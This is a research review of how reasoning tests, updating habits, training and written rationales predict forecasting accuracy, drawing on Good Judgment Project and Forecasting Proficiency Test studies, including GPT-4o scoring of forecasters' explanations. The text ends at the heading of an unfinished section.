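Most of the tasks are available in the Forecasting Research Institute's *fpt-battery*, a free software package. One measures denominator neglect, the tendency to judge a chance by the number of ways to win and ignore the total. For example, many people find 9 chances in 100 more attractive than 1 in 10, even though 9% is worse than 10%. In the package's version, people have five seconds to choose between a small lottery with 10 coins and a large one with 400, and they win if they draw a gold coin. If the small lottery has 1 gold coin and the large one has 36, the small one offers the better chance, 10% rather than 9%. The large lottery is the better choice in half of the trials, so people can't do well by always picking the small one.

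The Bayesian updating task measures how well people revise a probability as evidence arrives. Suppose one urn has 70 red balls and 30 blue ones, and another has 30 red and 70 blue. Someone picks an urn at random, draws a red ball, puts it back, and draws red again. The chance of two reds is .7 × .7 = .49 with the mostly red urn and .3 × .3 = .09 with the other, so the probability that it is the mostly red urn is

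.49 / (.49 + .09) ≈ .84.

If the next ball is blue, the probability falls back to .70, because one blue ball cancels out one red. With urns split 60/40 instead of 70/30, two reds would raise the probability only to .69. The task uses both splits, so people have to notice how strong the evidence is as well as which urn it favors. They judge which urn the balls are coming from in an easier version, and estimate the chance that the next ball will be blue in a harder one. After two reds from the 70/30 urns, that chance is .84 × .3 + .16 × .7, or about 36%.

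The Berlin Numeracy test has similar problems in words. In one, 500 of a town's 1,000 people sing in a choir. The choir includes 100 men, and the town has 300 other men. A randomly chosen man has a 25% chance of being in the choir, because 100 of the town's 400 men are in it. People who get this wrong often divide by 500, the size of the choir.

Three more tasks come from a battery called Adult Decision Making Competence. People apply a stated rule to a table comparing television sets, rate options described in different ways, and estimate the chances of various events. The last task checks for contradictions, such as rating a car accident in the next year as more likely than one in the next five years. The project also used a separate questionnaire, developed in *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025), on how well people understand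 and apply the rules of probability. The other tasks include matrix puzzles, number series and extending the trend on a noisy chart.

### How much testing is enough

*Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the reasoning tests predict accuracy and which are worth the time. It uses data from the Forecasting Proficiency Test project, so it is a closer look at the same evidence, not independent confirmation.

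In a pilot, 170 people recruited on Facebook took the tests in two weekly surveys and answered 15 forecasting questions in a third. The tests gave 20 scores per person, and the simple average of these scores correlated −.70 with forecast error. In the main study, about eight months later, 1,194 people answered 36 questions, and the correlation was about −.67. The researchers also scored the new participants with a formula estimated from the pilot. These scores correlated .99 with those from a formula fitted to the new data, so a tester could score people as they finish without refitting the formula.

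The full battery took about 103 minutes, but much shorter versions did nearly as well in the pilot.

| Tests | Typical time | Correlation with forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection, denominator neglect (two versions), Berlin Numeracy, vocabulary, number series | 17 minutes | −.61 |
| The same, plus matrix puzzles and an abstract reasoning test | 38 minutes | −.67 |
| All tests | 103 minutes | −.70 |

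Merkle and colleagues chose the 17-minute set for how much it revealed per minute about overall test performance. Because they didn't choose it for its correlation with forecasts, the −.61 correlation is more trustworthy. But with only 170 people, the true correlation could easily be anywhere from about −.51 to −.70.

They also simulated an adaptive test, which scores people after every task and uses the result to pick the next one. Denominator neglect came first because it was the most informative test for an average person, and it alone had a correlation stronger than −.5 with forecast error. After about an hour, further testing hardly improved prediction. The procedure chose nearly the same order for everyone, so most organisations could give all applicants the same short test and lose little predictive accuracy.

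A bigger problem for repeated use is that the puzzles become familiar. Yagudin, Grilo and Leech (2023) write in *Good judgment* that about half of new participants have already seen the Cognitive Reflection Test. It surely also appears in language models' training text. Anyone who remembers that the answer to the bat-and-ball question is 5 cents will get it right without resisting the intuitive wrong answer.

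### Why the tests separate weak forecasters better than strong ones

Merkle and colleagues found that most of the tests gave more information about people with below-average scores than about people with high ones. Item response theory explains why. Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, describe its most common form for right-or-wrong items, the two-parameter curve. The probability that a person gets an item right is

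P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the person's ability, with 0 as the average and 1 as one standard deviation above it. The difficulty b is the ability at which a person has a 50% chance of success. The discrimination a controls how steeply the curve rises around that point.

Take a fairly easy item with b = −1 and a = 1.5:

| Ability (θ) | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|
| −2 | 18% |
| −1 | 50% |
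| 0 | 82% |
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 99% |

The item clearly separates someone at −2 from someone at −1, but it barely separates a good forecaster at 1 from an excellent one at 2, since both will almost always get it right. The information an item gives at a particular ability is a²P(1 − P), and more information means a smaller margin of error in the estimate of θ. This item gives about five and a half times as much information at −1 as at 1.

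Merkle and colleagues treated each test as one item, with a score between 0 and 1 instead of right or wrong. The average score follows the same S-shaped curve, and they modeled people at the top or bottom of the scale separately. They set the top of each scale at the highest score in the pilot, so any higher score later counted as equal to it. They note that this could hide differences among exceptional people.

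Harder questions would help measure skilled forecasters. Setti and colleagues built a similar model for the forecasting questions, in which a person's errors typically have a spread of σ / e^(aθ). Here σ is the question's difficulty, θ is the person's ability, and a sets how quickly errors shrink as ability rises. If a is 0.5, for example, a forecaster one standard deviation above average makes errors about 61% as large as the average person's. They found that questions with a larger σ measured skilled forecasters better.

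A test can be uninformative in Merkle and colleagues' analysis and still help identify good forecasters. Their model assumes that all the tests measure one ability, and a test is informative if its scores closely track that ability. The chart task gave little information by this standard, and its scores correlated at most .30 with those of any other test. But it might measure something relevant to forecasting that the other tests miss. Merkle and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest models with several abilities, although those would need more data.

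### Why the correlations are so much higher than in the tournament

One explanation is that the Good Judgment Project's volunteers were too similar in ability, which weakens correlations. Psychologists call this range restriction. If r is the correlation in the narrow group and test scores in the wider population are u times as spread out, the correlation in the population should be

ur / √(1 + r²(u² − 1)),

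provided the relationship is otherwise the same. With r = .23 and u = 1.5, this gives .345 / 1.03, or about .33. To reach .67, scores in the population would have to be 3.8 times as spread out as among the volunteers, which is hard to believe.

Results from the less educated paid workers in the follow-up tournament support the same conclusion. Himmelstein and colleagues found that no reasoning test correlated above .30 with forecasting skill in that group.

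Battery length explains some of the rest. The tournament figure of .23 is for one 12-item test with a reliability of .71. The 20 scores in Merkle and colleagues' pilot correlated .33 with one another on average, which implies a reliability of about .91 for their mean. But the Good Judgment Project also gave several tests, and the traits that Mellers and colleagues combined correlated only .31 with accuracy. Applying the formula with u = 1.5 raises that figure to about .44, which still leaves a large gap.

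Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the forecasting questions. Every question in the newer project was about the future value of something with a past record, such as an exchange rate. Someone who understands how a series of numbers tends to move can make a decent forecast without knowing much about the subject. Forecasting a coup or a treaty depends more on knowledge of the particular case. Tournament forecasters could also keep revising their forecasts for months, and how often they did so was much more strongly linked to accuracy than their test scores were. People in the newer project had less chance to make up for weak reasoning with hard work.

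Quantile answers may strengthen the correlation further, because there is no limit to how far a quantile can be from the outcome, whereas a Brier score can't be worse than 2. In Zhu and colleagues' study, later scores were close together for people who had been accurate in the earlier surveys but varied widely for those who had been inaccurate. Some participants also misunderstood the format and gave their five values in reverse order. A confused or inattentive person will probably do badly on coins and urns as well, and a few huge errors can strongly affect a correlation. If this happened often, the −.67 partly measures whether people could follow the instructions.

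The quantile format's better reliability is a less convincing explanation, because the Good Judgment Project's forecasters answered so many questions that their Brier scores were already reliable. Better reliability does help explain how a handful of questions can be enough to measure skill. Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy in one survey correlated with accuracy in another at .58 for quantile answers and only .26 for probabilities.

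An organisation that recruits from a general pool of applicants can therefore use a short battery to screen out people who are likely to forecast badly. The battery is likely to be less useful for choosing among graduates. If their test scores are only two-thirds as spread out as those in the general sample, the same formula reduces a correlation of .67 to about .52. The actual correlation could well be lower, because the tests do a poor job of separating strong candidates.

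Short test batteries will probably also predict accuracy less well on other kinds of questions. *Predicting progress* describes a three-year tournament in which 520 people forecast global trends, mostly numerical ones such as armed conflict and carbon dioxide concentrations, and fluid intelligence was of limited help. Even for numerical trends, reasoning tests' past record doesn't guarantee that they will predict accuracy. How far ahead people forecast may matter as well.

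### Is rational thinking different from intelligence?

Denominator neglect and the urn task come from research on errors in judgment, while matrix puzzles come from research on intelligence. The psychologist Keith Stanovich has long argued that the two fields study different things, and that intelligence tests miss much of what makes a person rational. Intelligence tests give people a defined problem and instructions to do their best. In daily life, people have to notice for themselves when a situation calls for careful thought, and very intelligent people sometimes don't.

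Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak developed the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, which has about 20 subtests. Some resemble tasks in the forecasting battery, including tests of framing, probability and ratio bias (also called denominator neglect). Others measure financial knowledge, superstition and belief in conspiracies. Yagudin and colleagues report that the full assessment correlates at .695 with a composite measure of cognitive ability, so the two share about 48% of their variance. They would share more if both were perfectly reliable.

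A correlation of that size makes it harder to argue that intelligence tests largely miss rational thinking, but it doesn't show that rationality and intelligence are the same. Yagudin and colleagues point out that it is about as high as the correlation between IQ and reading comprehension, and schools have good reasons to test reading separately. Stanovich's other evidence includes many errors in judgment that are only weakly related to intelligence or unrelated to it. His participants were mostly university students, and low correlations are expected in a group with similar intelligence scores. This range restriction should therefore make the near-zero correlations less striking, although Yagudin and colleagues think it makes them more striking.

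The psychologist Stuart Ritchie argued in 2017 that nobody had shown that the assessment has incremental validity, meaning that it predicts important outcomes better than an IQ test alone. Yagudin and colleagues checked all the papers that cited the assessment, found no further work on its measurement properties, and largely agreed with Ritchie.

Stanovich's side has some evidence of incremental validity. In a 2011 study, Toplak and colleagues gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test and a set of problems on which people often make biased judgments. Reflection scores explained a further 11.2% of the variance in performance on those problems after the researchers had accounted for intelligence, self-control and thinking style. But Ritchie was asking about real-world outcomes, and these problems were other laboratory puzzles, some of which also have tempting wrong answers.

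Forecasting accuracy is closer to what Ritchie asked for. Himmelstein's team reports that sensitivity to base rates and Bayesian reasoning predict accuracy after controlling for traditional measures of general intelligence. This is the best evidence so far that tests of judgment add predictive power to intelligence tests, but it is weaker than it may appear, because an imperfect intelligence test can't fully control for intelligence.

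Suppose matrix puzzles, the urn task and forecasting accuracy all reflect a single ability, which correlates .7 with each test and .8 with accuracy. Each test will then correlate .56 with accuracy, and the two tests will correlate .49 with each other. If researchers control for matrix scores, the urn task will still correlate about .40 with accuracy because it captures parts of the ability that the matrix puzzles missed. Researchers could mistake this for evidence that the urn task measures a separate skill. Controlling for several good intelligence tests at once reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

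Some tests of rational thinking also have little connection with forecasting. In one test, people choose which facts they need to judge a hypothesis. For example, to decide whether a fever is a sign of flu, they need to know how common fever is among people with flu and among people without flu. Most people don't ask for the second number. Yagudin and colleagues cite results in which 41% of superforecasters chose a correct pair of facts, compared with 36% of ordinary forecasters and 32% of undergraduates.

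Questionnaires on personality and thinking style have not done better than ability tests either. In *Personality, Cognitive Style, Motivation, and Aptitude Predict Systematic Trends in Analytic Forecasting*, 927 people answered 129 geopolitical questions over a year. The researchers reduced a long battery of questionnaires to four dimensions, and none predicted accuracy better than aptitude measures such as scores on the SAT, the US college admissions test.

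## How open-mindedness, training and belief updating affect accuracy

A test can help an organisation pick good forecasters without showing how people become good at forecasting. Ideally, researchers would find out what makes people accurate through randomised experiments that change one factor at a time. They have done this for training and for the amount of information people see. The evidence on open-mindedness and on how people revise their forecasts is mostly correlational, which makes it harder to interpret.

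### Open-mindedness and the search for information

Actively open-minded thinking was only weakly linked to accuracy in the Good Judgment Project (a correlation of −.10 with Brier scores). It might help by making people look for more information before they answer. Haran, Ritov and Mellers tested this in three online experiments with Amazon Mechanical Turk workers (*The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, 2013).

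In the first, 183 people saw a screen of objects, such as 47 balls in four colours, for four seconds at a time. They could look as often as they liked before saying which colour was most common. They also gave a range they were 80% sure contained the total number of balls. On average they looked 5.7 times, and people who looked more times chose the right colour more often (r = .42).

The participants also filled in questionnaires on open-mindedness and three other traits: enjoyment of hard thinking, perseverance, and insistence on the best option rather than a good enough one. Only open-mindedness predicted both how often people looked and how well they did. It correlated about .25 with the number of looks, .18 with correct choices and .28 with ranges that contained the true total.

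Haran and colleagues concluded that open-minded people did better because they looked more. Their figures support this for the choices. After allowing for open-mindedness, the number of looks had a link of about .40 with correct choices. Multiplying this by the .25 link between open-mindedness and looks gives .10, a little over half of the .18 link between open-mindedness and correct choices. The remainder was too small to distinguish from zero. For the ranges, extra looks account for only about a fifth of the link with open-mindedness by the same calculation.

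In the second experiment, Haran and colleagues fixed the amount of information by randomly assigning 220 new participants to see each screen two, five or eight times. People chose correctly 61% of the time after two looks, 72% after five and 71% after eight, so more information improved their choices up to a point. Open-mindedness no longer predicted performance. The researchers inferred that open-mindedness helps people gather information but, at least in this task, doesn't help them use it better.

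That inference is plausible, but the experiment was too small to settle it. Judging from the reported statistics, no trait correlated with performance above about .11. With 220 people, a measured correlation of .11 is compatible with a true correlation as high as .24, which is above the .18 found for choices in the first experiment. The task also gave participants little chance to show open-mindedness because, as Haran and colleagues acknowledge, nobody had a prior opinion about the balls that the evidence could overturn.

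In the third experiment, 200 people predicted the winners of ten American football games from an unnamed past week. They could ask for up to ten facts about each game, such as the teams' records and injuries, and asked for about two. Open-minded people again asked for more, and they also made more correct predictions in the six games that the team with the better record won (r of about .21). The other four games were upsets, and the facts misled people. In those games, people who asked for more facts made much worse predictions (r = −.50), and open-minded people did slightly worse than others, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

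Nobody can tell in advance which games will be upsets, so the total over all ten matters to a forecaster. Someone who always picked the team with the better record would have got six right, and the participants averaged 5.65, so more information could hardly have improved their scores. The experiment is better evidence that open-minded people collect more facts and base their picks on them than that they forecast better.

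Chang, Chen and colleagues analysed all four years of the tournament in *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) and found that neither open-mindedness nor perseverance significantly predicted accuracy in any year, while cognitive ability did in every year. The questionnaires may partly explain this. Stanovich and Toplak note in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (2023) that researchers mostly measure open-mindedness by asking people about themselves and seldom by observing what they do. People can easily agree that they should consider evidence against their beliefs and then not do it. Counting how many facts someone asks for avoids this problem.

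### Three measures of updating

In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) used tournament logs from the Good Judgment Project to study how people revise their forecasts. The data covered the project's four years and included more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 questions. The main sample was 515 people who worked alone and had updated their forecasts on at least ten questions.

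Suppose a question asks whether a central bank will raise interest rates by the end of June, and one forecaster leaves this history:

| Date | Forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 30% | first forecast |
| 20 March | 30% | none (re-entered) |
| 10 April | 40% | up 10 points |
| 5 May | 35% | down 5 points |
| 10 June | 60% | up 25 points |

Update frequency is the number of forecasts, counting the first but not the re-entered one, so it is 4 in this example. Update size is the average size of the changes, ignoring direction, which is (10 + 5 + 25) / 3, or about 13 points. The confirmation rate is the share of forecasts that repeat the previous one, which is one in five, or 20%. The average person in the sample made two forecasts per question, changed their forecast by an average of 20 points and had a confirmation rate of 19%.

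These habits were at least as stable as accuracy. Between random halves of each person's questions, update frequency correlated .98 and update size .79, compared with .75 for Brier scores. The researchers then used habits on one half to predict accuracy on the other. People who made larger updates had worse Brier scores (.45), and people who updated more often had better ones (−.32). Confirmation rate alone barely correlated with accuracy (.04), but among people with the same update frequency and size, those who confirmed more were somewhat less accurate.

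Splitting the sample at the median frequency (1.6 forecasts) and the median size (19 points) gives four groups. Scores use the 0-to-2 scale.

| Updating habit | Brier score | Calibration error | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 | 0.023 | 0.174 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 | 0.014 | 0.224 |
| Small and frequent | 0.292 | 0.002 | 0.293 |

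People who made small, frequent updates were better calibrated, but most of their advantage came from better resolution, which accounts for 0.119 of the 0.140 gap between the best and worst groups.

Frequent updaters scored higher on political knowledge and open-mindedness but not on fluid intelligence, while people who made small updates scored higher on fluid intelligence but not on the other two. All of these associations were modest. The association between open-mindedness and frequent updating fits Haran and colleagues' account, especially because frequent updaters also clicked on more news links.

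Updating habits have a practical advantage over a track record, because an organisation can calculate them before any question has closed. In Atanasov and colleagues' analysis, how often forecasters updated and how large their updates were still helped predict their accuracy after accounting for their accuracy on other questions, though size mattered only about a quarter as much as before.

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) reports stronger correlations from the same tournament. Update size correlated .57 with accuracy and the number of forecasts per question correlated .52, compared with .70 for accuracy in the previous season. The researchers reported absolute values, but smaller updates went with higher accuracy. These figures are higher partly because the researchers multiplied each person's accuracy by the share of questions they had answered, which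 rewards active forecasters, and measured updating in the same season as accuracy.

### What an hour of training did

The project also ran a randomized trial of training in each of its four years, with between about 200 and 400 forecasters in each year's analysis. The training never took more than an hour. In the first year, some people learned to reason with probabilities and others to think through scenarios. The team combined the two in the second year, and in the third it added political science and named the module CHAMPS KNOW, after its ten principles:

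| Letter | Advice |
|---|---|
| C | Start from comparison classes: how often have similar events happened? |
| H | Hunt for the right information |
| A | Adjust forecasts when there is reason to |
| M | Use mathematical and statistical models |
| P | Carry out post-mortems on past forecasts |
| S | Select questions where you have an advantage (later, decide how much effort each deserves) |
| K | Know the powerful players and what they want |
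| N | Consider the norms and procedures of institutions |
| O | Take in other perspectives |
| W | Allow for wildcards such as accidents |

Chang and colleagues illustrate comparison classes with the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2003. By their count, 26 of 194 countries (about 13%) had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, including 3 of 18 (about 17%) in the Middle East. Analysts would have needed strong evidence to move from either rate to near certainty, and the intelligence assessments included no base rate.

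Forecasters who had an hour of training got better Brier scores than the control group every year. In the first year, the improvement was 10% for probability training and 11% for scenario training. In the next three years, it was 12%, 6% and 7%. (The paper's abstract gives the range as 6% to 11%.) In the second year, the difference was about 0.6 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen trained forecaster would beat an untrained one about two times in three.

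The gains were smaller after the team added the political principles. The questions and many of the forecasters had also changed, so this doesn't show that the new material did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. In the fourth year, trained forecasters marked which principles they had used for a forecast. Forecasts based on comparison classes were more accurate, but using the political principles, as a group, was not linked to accuracy. Forecasters chose which principles to apply, so skilled forecasters may simply have been more likely to use comparison classes.

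Random assignment makes these trials much stronger evidence than the correlations, but dropout after assignment could still have made the groups differ. People in the training group had to finish the module before they could forecast, and the analysis included only people who attempted more than 30 questions. The extra hour of training may have put off less committed people, leaving a more motivated group. Consistent with this, the trained groups were smaller than the control group in the first and third years. However, trained forecasters in the fourth year reported spending 3.7 hours a week on forecasting and explaining their forecasts, compared with 4.1 hours in the control group, a difference that was not significant. If the module had screened out less motivated people, the trained forecasters should have spent more time than the control group.

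### Do small updates make forecasts better?

Training also changed how people updated their forecasts. Atanasov and colleagues found that trained forecasters' updates were 12% smaller on average and about 15% more frequent, although the difference in frequency fell just short of statistical significance. They then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of training's effect on accuracy came through these changes. Smaller updates accounted for 29% of the effect, with a margin of error from 9% to 55%. More frequent updates accounted for 17%, but the true figure could be zero.

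The researchers randomized training, so it is reasonable to say that training caused smaller updates. But they did not randomize update size. The claim that smaller updates then improved accuracy assumes that nothing else caused both, and their own results make that assumption doubtful.

Small updates are largely a sign of a good first forecast. People whose updates were one standard deviation smaller made first forecasts that were 0.12 standard deviations better, but last forecasts that were only 0.04 better. Their small updates can't have caused the better first forecasts, because the updates came later. A good first forecast also leaves less room to update. Someone who starts at 70% on an event that later happens has at most 30 points left to move, whereas someone who starts at 20% may have to move 80.

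Atanasov and colleagues also simulated the effect of everyone making smaller or larger updates. Shrinking all the updates by 30% made people's last forecasts about 4% worse, while enlarging the updates by 20% to 30% made those forecasts 0.3% better. Even people who already made small updates would have gained slightly from larger ones. The researchers therefore warn against telling forecasters to make smaller updates.

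Random error in people's judgments could explain why good first forecasts and small updates go together. *Bias, Information, Noise*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), introduced a model that splits improvements in forecasting into less systematic error (bias), more information and less random error (noise). The blog Commoncog quotes Satopää as saying that training reduced noise but, unexpectedly, did not reduce bias, and it was not among the methods that added information.

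Noise in a forecaster's stated probabilities makes their updates larger. If those probabilities scatter around the forecaster's real opinion with a standard deviation of 10 points, two successive forecasts will differ by about 11 points on average even when no news has arrived. A less noisy forecaster will start closer to the right number and make smaller updates, without either causing the other. Two of Atanasov and colleagues' suggestions for how training worked are consistent with this explanation, since starting from base rates and averaging several sources would both reduce noise.

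Another of their analyses seems at first to show that large updates are overreactions. If a forecaster handles evidence perfectly, the squared changes in their probability, including the final jump to 0 or 1 when the outcome is known, should add up on average to

p(1 − p),

where p is the first forecast. After a first forecast of 30%, the expected total is 0.21. In the interest-rate example, the total is 0.235 if the bank raises rates and 0.435 if it doesn't, though a single question proves nothing. Averaged over many questions, people who made large updates exceeded the benchmark by 0.074, and people who made small ones by only 0.006.

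The simulation, however, showed that people changed their forecasts slightly too little. Bad first forecasts can explain why the two results differ. Suppose someone carelessly starts at 5% when the evidence supports 50%, then moves to 50%. The squared change is about 0.20, far above the 0.05 that the benchmark allows for the entire question, even though the correction was right.

### Frequent updating and effort

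Frequent updating is a more plausible cause of accuracy. As Mellers and colleagues had found in the first two years, it was unrelated to the accuracy of people's first forecasts but was the best predictor of the accuracy of their last ones. Frequent updaters may have gained their advantage by taking in news, or they may just have worked harder. They logged in much more often than other people, and the scoring rewarded this because a forecast counted every day until its owner changed it. Someone who checked the news weekly therefore had an advantage over an equally able person who checked monthly.

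Many forecasts need regular revision even when there is no news. Suppose a coup has a 20% chance of happening within 100 days and is equally likely on any day. If nothing has happened after 50 days, the probability should be about 11%, and with ten days left it should be about 2%. A forecaster who remembers to lower the probability will make small, frequent updates and score well without special insight into coups.

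The online discussion *Is the one-hour training module publicly available?* raises the same objection to the training trials. Trained forecasters made more predictions per question than the control group, though not more in total, so training may have worked partly by making people take the task more seriously. Chang and colleagues found that forecasts per question accounted for a significant part of the training effect in the first and third years but not in the second and fourth.

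First forecasts are a cleaner test of training, because diligence in revising cannot improve them. In Atanasov and colleagues' data, trained people's first forecasts were better by 0.04 standard deviations, just short of statistical significance. That comparison holds update size constant, which probably hides some of the benefit, because people who make small updates also tend to make better first forecasts. Mellers and colleagues' earlier study of individual differences found that training still predicted accuracy on first forecasts. Effort therefore probably explains only part of the effect of training.

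Effort explains much less about update size. Among people who updated equally often, those who made smaller changes logged in less and clicked on no more news links than those who made larger ones. Some kinds of effort did not help accuracy either. People who more often re-entered the same number, which requires visiting the site, were if anything less accurate.

Forecasters in the tournament chose when to update, so it is hard to separate the value of updating from the diligence of people who do it. An experimenter could separate the two by requiring a random half of forecasters to revisit every question weekly. Because of this problem, Atanasov and Himmelstein recommend measures of updating mainly to organisers looking for talent, and less to forecasters who want to improve.

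### Where the pattern weakens

The link between small updates and accuracy depends on the kind of question. As in the coup example, timing mattered and the event did not happen in 73% of the tournament questions that the researchers could classify. Small updates clearly predicted accuracy on these questions. On the rest, which included events that did happen, the estimated link was about a third as strong and not statistically significant. Only 165 forecasters had answered enough of those remaining questions, so the estimate is rough. Still, it gives limited support to Atanasov and colleagues' view that their results would have held if more questions had ended in change. Frequent updating predicted accuracy about equally well on both kinds of question.

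Among superforecasters, those who made smaller updates were again more accurate. Those who updated more often also tended to be more accurate, but this link was weaker than in the main sample and not statistically significant. The analysis included only 175 superforecasters, and people who already update often may gain little from updating even more.

In a tournament on slow-moving global trends, how much people updated their forecasts did not predict their accuracy. In *Utilizing Correlational Analysis to Identify Traits of Successful Forecasters*, Liu, Clark and colleagues studied year-ahead forecasts of armed conflicts, US poverty, infant mortality and carbon dioxide levels. Participants made an estimate, read other participants' estimates and reasons, and could then revise their own. The size of the revision had a correlation of 0.00 to 0.01 with the error of the revised estimate.

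Even if updating improves accuracy, at least two things could explain this null result. Few people changed their answers, which left little variation to correlate with accuracy. People whose first estimates were far off also had the most reason to change them, so their worse starting point could have hidden any improvement from updating. The tournament also measured a single response to other people's arguments, whereas the Good Judgment Project's logs recorded months of responses to events. The result does show that a measure of updating from one kind of tournament may not predict accuracy in another.

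Small changes to a forecast can be a bad sign. Atanasov and colleagues cite a 2009 study of companies' supply chains, in which experts adjusted a statistical model's forecasts. Small adjustments made the forecasts worse, while large ones improved them. Perhaps the experts made small changes to look attentive, and large ones only when they had information that the model lacked. The best updating pattern also depends on how news arrives. Drug trial results come out in a few highly informative steps, so a forecaster who changed an estimate by only five percentage points after a failed trial would be underreacting.

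## What written explanations reveal about accuracy

An organisation can measure updating habits only if people forecast the same question more than once. Often it has only one forecast and a few sentences explaining it, as in an analyst's memo. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Christopher Karvetski, Sheldon Huang and colleagues tested how much such explanations, or rationales, reveal about accuracy, using those that forecasters wrote during the Good Judgment Project's four seasons.

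### Sixty patterns and one score

The researchers began by describing sixty reasoning patterns, which they call Explanation Quality Markers. For each one they predicted whether it would go with better accuracy, worse accuracy or neither. Here are three of them:

| Pattern | What the forecaster does | Predicted link with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical Reasoning | Uses past cases or data, for example to work out a base rate | Positive |
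| Simplification Bias | Reduces a complicated situation to one simple view | Negative |
| Causal Reasoning | Names something that will drive the outcome and works it into the forecast | Neutral |

Causal reasoning was predicted neither to help nor to hurt accuracy, because earlier research suggested that it comes easily to people without making them more accurate. It appeared in 77% of the rationales, while statistical reasoning appeared in only 19%.

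GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then scored every rationale on all sixty patterns, giving 0 for no evidence, 1 for partial evidence and 2 for clear evidence. One forecaster gave a 2% chance that six-party talks with North Korea would resume before 2014. The forecaster wrote on 20 December 2013 that time was running out and that North Korea's leader had shown no willingness to discuss nuclear weapons. This rationale uses the deadline and a causal argument but no base rate.

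The researchers kept only each person's first rationale on a yes-or-no question, and only if it had at least ten words. Many of the shorter ones were stock phrases, such as "Affirming prior forecast," which appeared more than 37,000 times. These filters left 55,463 rationales with a median length of 35 words. Scoring them cost about $400.

Ten patterns were too rare to use. The researchers combined the other fifty into one score with lasso regression, which gives weights to useful predictors and sets the other weights to zero. They fitted the weights on four-fifths of the questions and tested them on the remaining fifth, so a forecast's own outcome never influenced its score. Because some questions are harder than others, they compared each forecast's Brier score with the Brier score of a median forecast, taken from up to 11 forecasts that other people had just made.

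The combined score correlated .19 with the accuracy of single forecasts. Among people who wrote at least ten rationales in a season, a score built the same way from their average patterns correlated .51 with their accuracy that season. With older text analysis, which relied mostly on counting types of words, the correlations were .06 and .39, respectively.

Of the 36 patterns clearly linked to forecasters' accuracy, 34 were linked in the predicted direction. One exception was complaining that a situation was too complex to forecast, which was associated with slightly better accuracy (.12).

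The weights are less useful as advice on how to reason. For single forecasts, extreme confidence (stating that an event will or will not happen) had the largest negative weight. But calling an outcome inevitable or impossible, which is nearly the same thing, had the second-largest positive weight. Regression can give opposite weights to overlapping predictors, so neither weight shows what a forecaster should write.

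The score was much better at identifying weak forecasts than excellent ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by this score. The average Brier score relative to the crowd improved by 0.09 from the lowest group to the third-lowest, but by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. A manager could use the sorting score to decide which forecasts need a second look, but it would be little help in choosing the best one.

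When a forecaster has a track record, it is still a better predictor of their later accuracy than their written explanations are. In a comparison across seasons, forecasters' later accuracy correlated .70 with their past accuracy and .55 with their rationale score. For the accuracy of single forecasts, the rationale score had a slightly higher correlation (.16) than past accuracy (.13).

### Why averaging raises the correlation

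Luck strongly affects whether a single forecast looks good, however well the forecaster explained it. Suppose skill accounts for 5% of the variance in accuracy between single forecasts, and luck for the other 95%. Even a perfect measure of skill would then correlate only √.05, or about .22, with accuracy. Averaging 20 forecasts per person divides the variance from luck by 20, from 95 to 4.75, and leaves the variance from skill at 5. Skill would then account for 5 / 9.75, or 51%, of the variance, and the same measure would correlate about .72 with accuracy. Averaging also makes the rationale score more reliable, since a good forecaster will sometimes write a lazy note.

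Averaging probably doesn't explain the whole rise from .19 to .51. The measure of forecasters' accuracy also rewarded frequent updating, and people who put more effort into their rationales may update more often. The results for rationale length fit this explanation. Length was almost unrelated to the accuracy of single forecasts (below .01) but correlated .24 with forecasters' accuracy over a season.

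Another worry is that GPT-4o's training data included news from after the tournament, which the model could have used to mark down rationales for forecasts that turned out wrong. Karvetski and colleagues therefore applied the same weights to a later study with different forecasters. Its questions resolved in summer 2025, after the model's training data ended in October 2023. The correlations were .16 for single forecasts and .46 for forecasters, so memorised outcomes can't explain much of the original result.

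### What human raters reward

In the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated some of the rationales from 1 to 5 for usefulness, based on how well each one applied the project's CHAMPS KNOW training principles. In the later study, people rated how helpful each rationale was for revising their own forecasts. The table gives the correlations with accuracy for rationales that had at least three ratings.

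| | Markers | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, single forecasts | .23 | .07 |
| Tournament, forecasters | .50 | .40 |
| Later study, single forecasts | .16 | .19 |
| Later study, forecasters | .46 | .33 |

The comparison in the first row is not quite fair to the raters, because GPT-4o saw the forecaster's probability and they did not. The marker with the largest positive weight was whether the rationale agreed with the probability, which nobody can judge from the rationale alone. The later study also shows that people can do as well as the markers on single forecasts, or slightly better.

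But raters in both studies liked long rationales. In the tournament, the square root of the word count correlated .62 with the average rating and −.03 with the accuracy of the forecast. In the later study, it correlated .53 with ratings. Raters also gave almost no weight to extreme confidence, which was the strongest warning sign of a bad forecast.

Disagreement among raters can't explain why the correlation in the tournament was only .07. Any two raters' scores correlated only .33 on average, but each rationale had about 11 ratings. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, the average of 11 such ratings has a reliability of about .84. The raters largely agreed on what a good rationale looks like, but their ratings had little to do with whether the forecast was accurate.

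This is a problem for any evaluation that grades judgment by how an answer reads. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which describes the Prophet Arena forecasting benchmark, uses a language model to grade other models' rationales on five dimensions, such as source selection and how well they combine evidence. Human raters used the same rubric, and on average their grades differed from the model's by less than half a point on a scale with a maximum of 4. Such agreement shows that an automated grader scores rationales much as people do. To show that the grades measure judgment, an evaluator has to compare them with outcomes and check that long answers don't get better grades just for being long.

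### When a model writes the explanation

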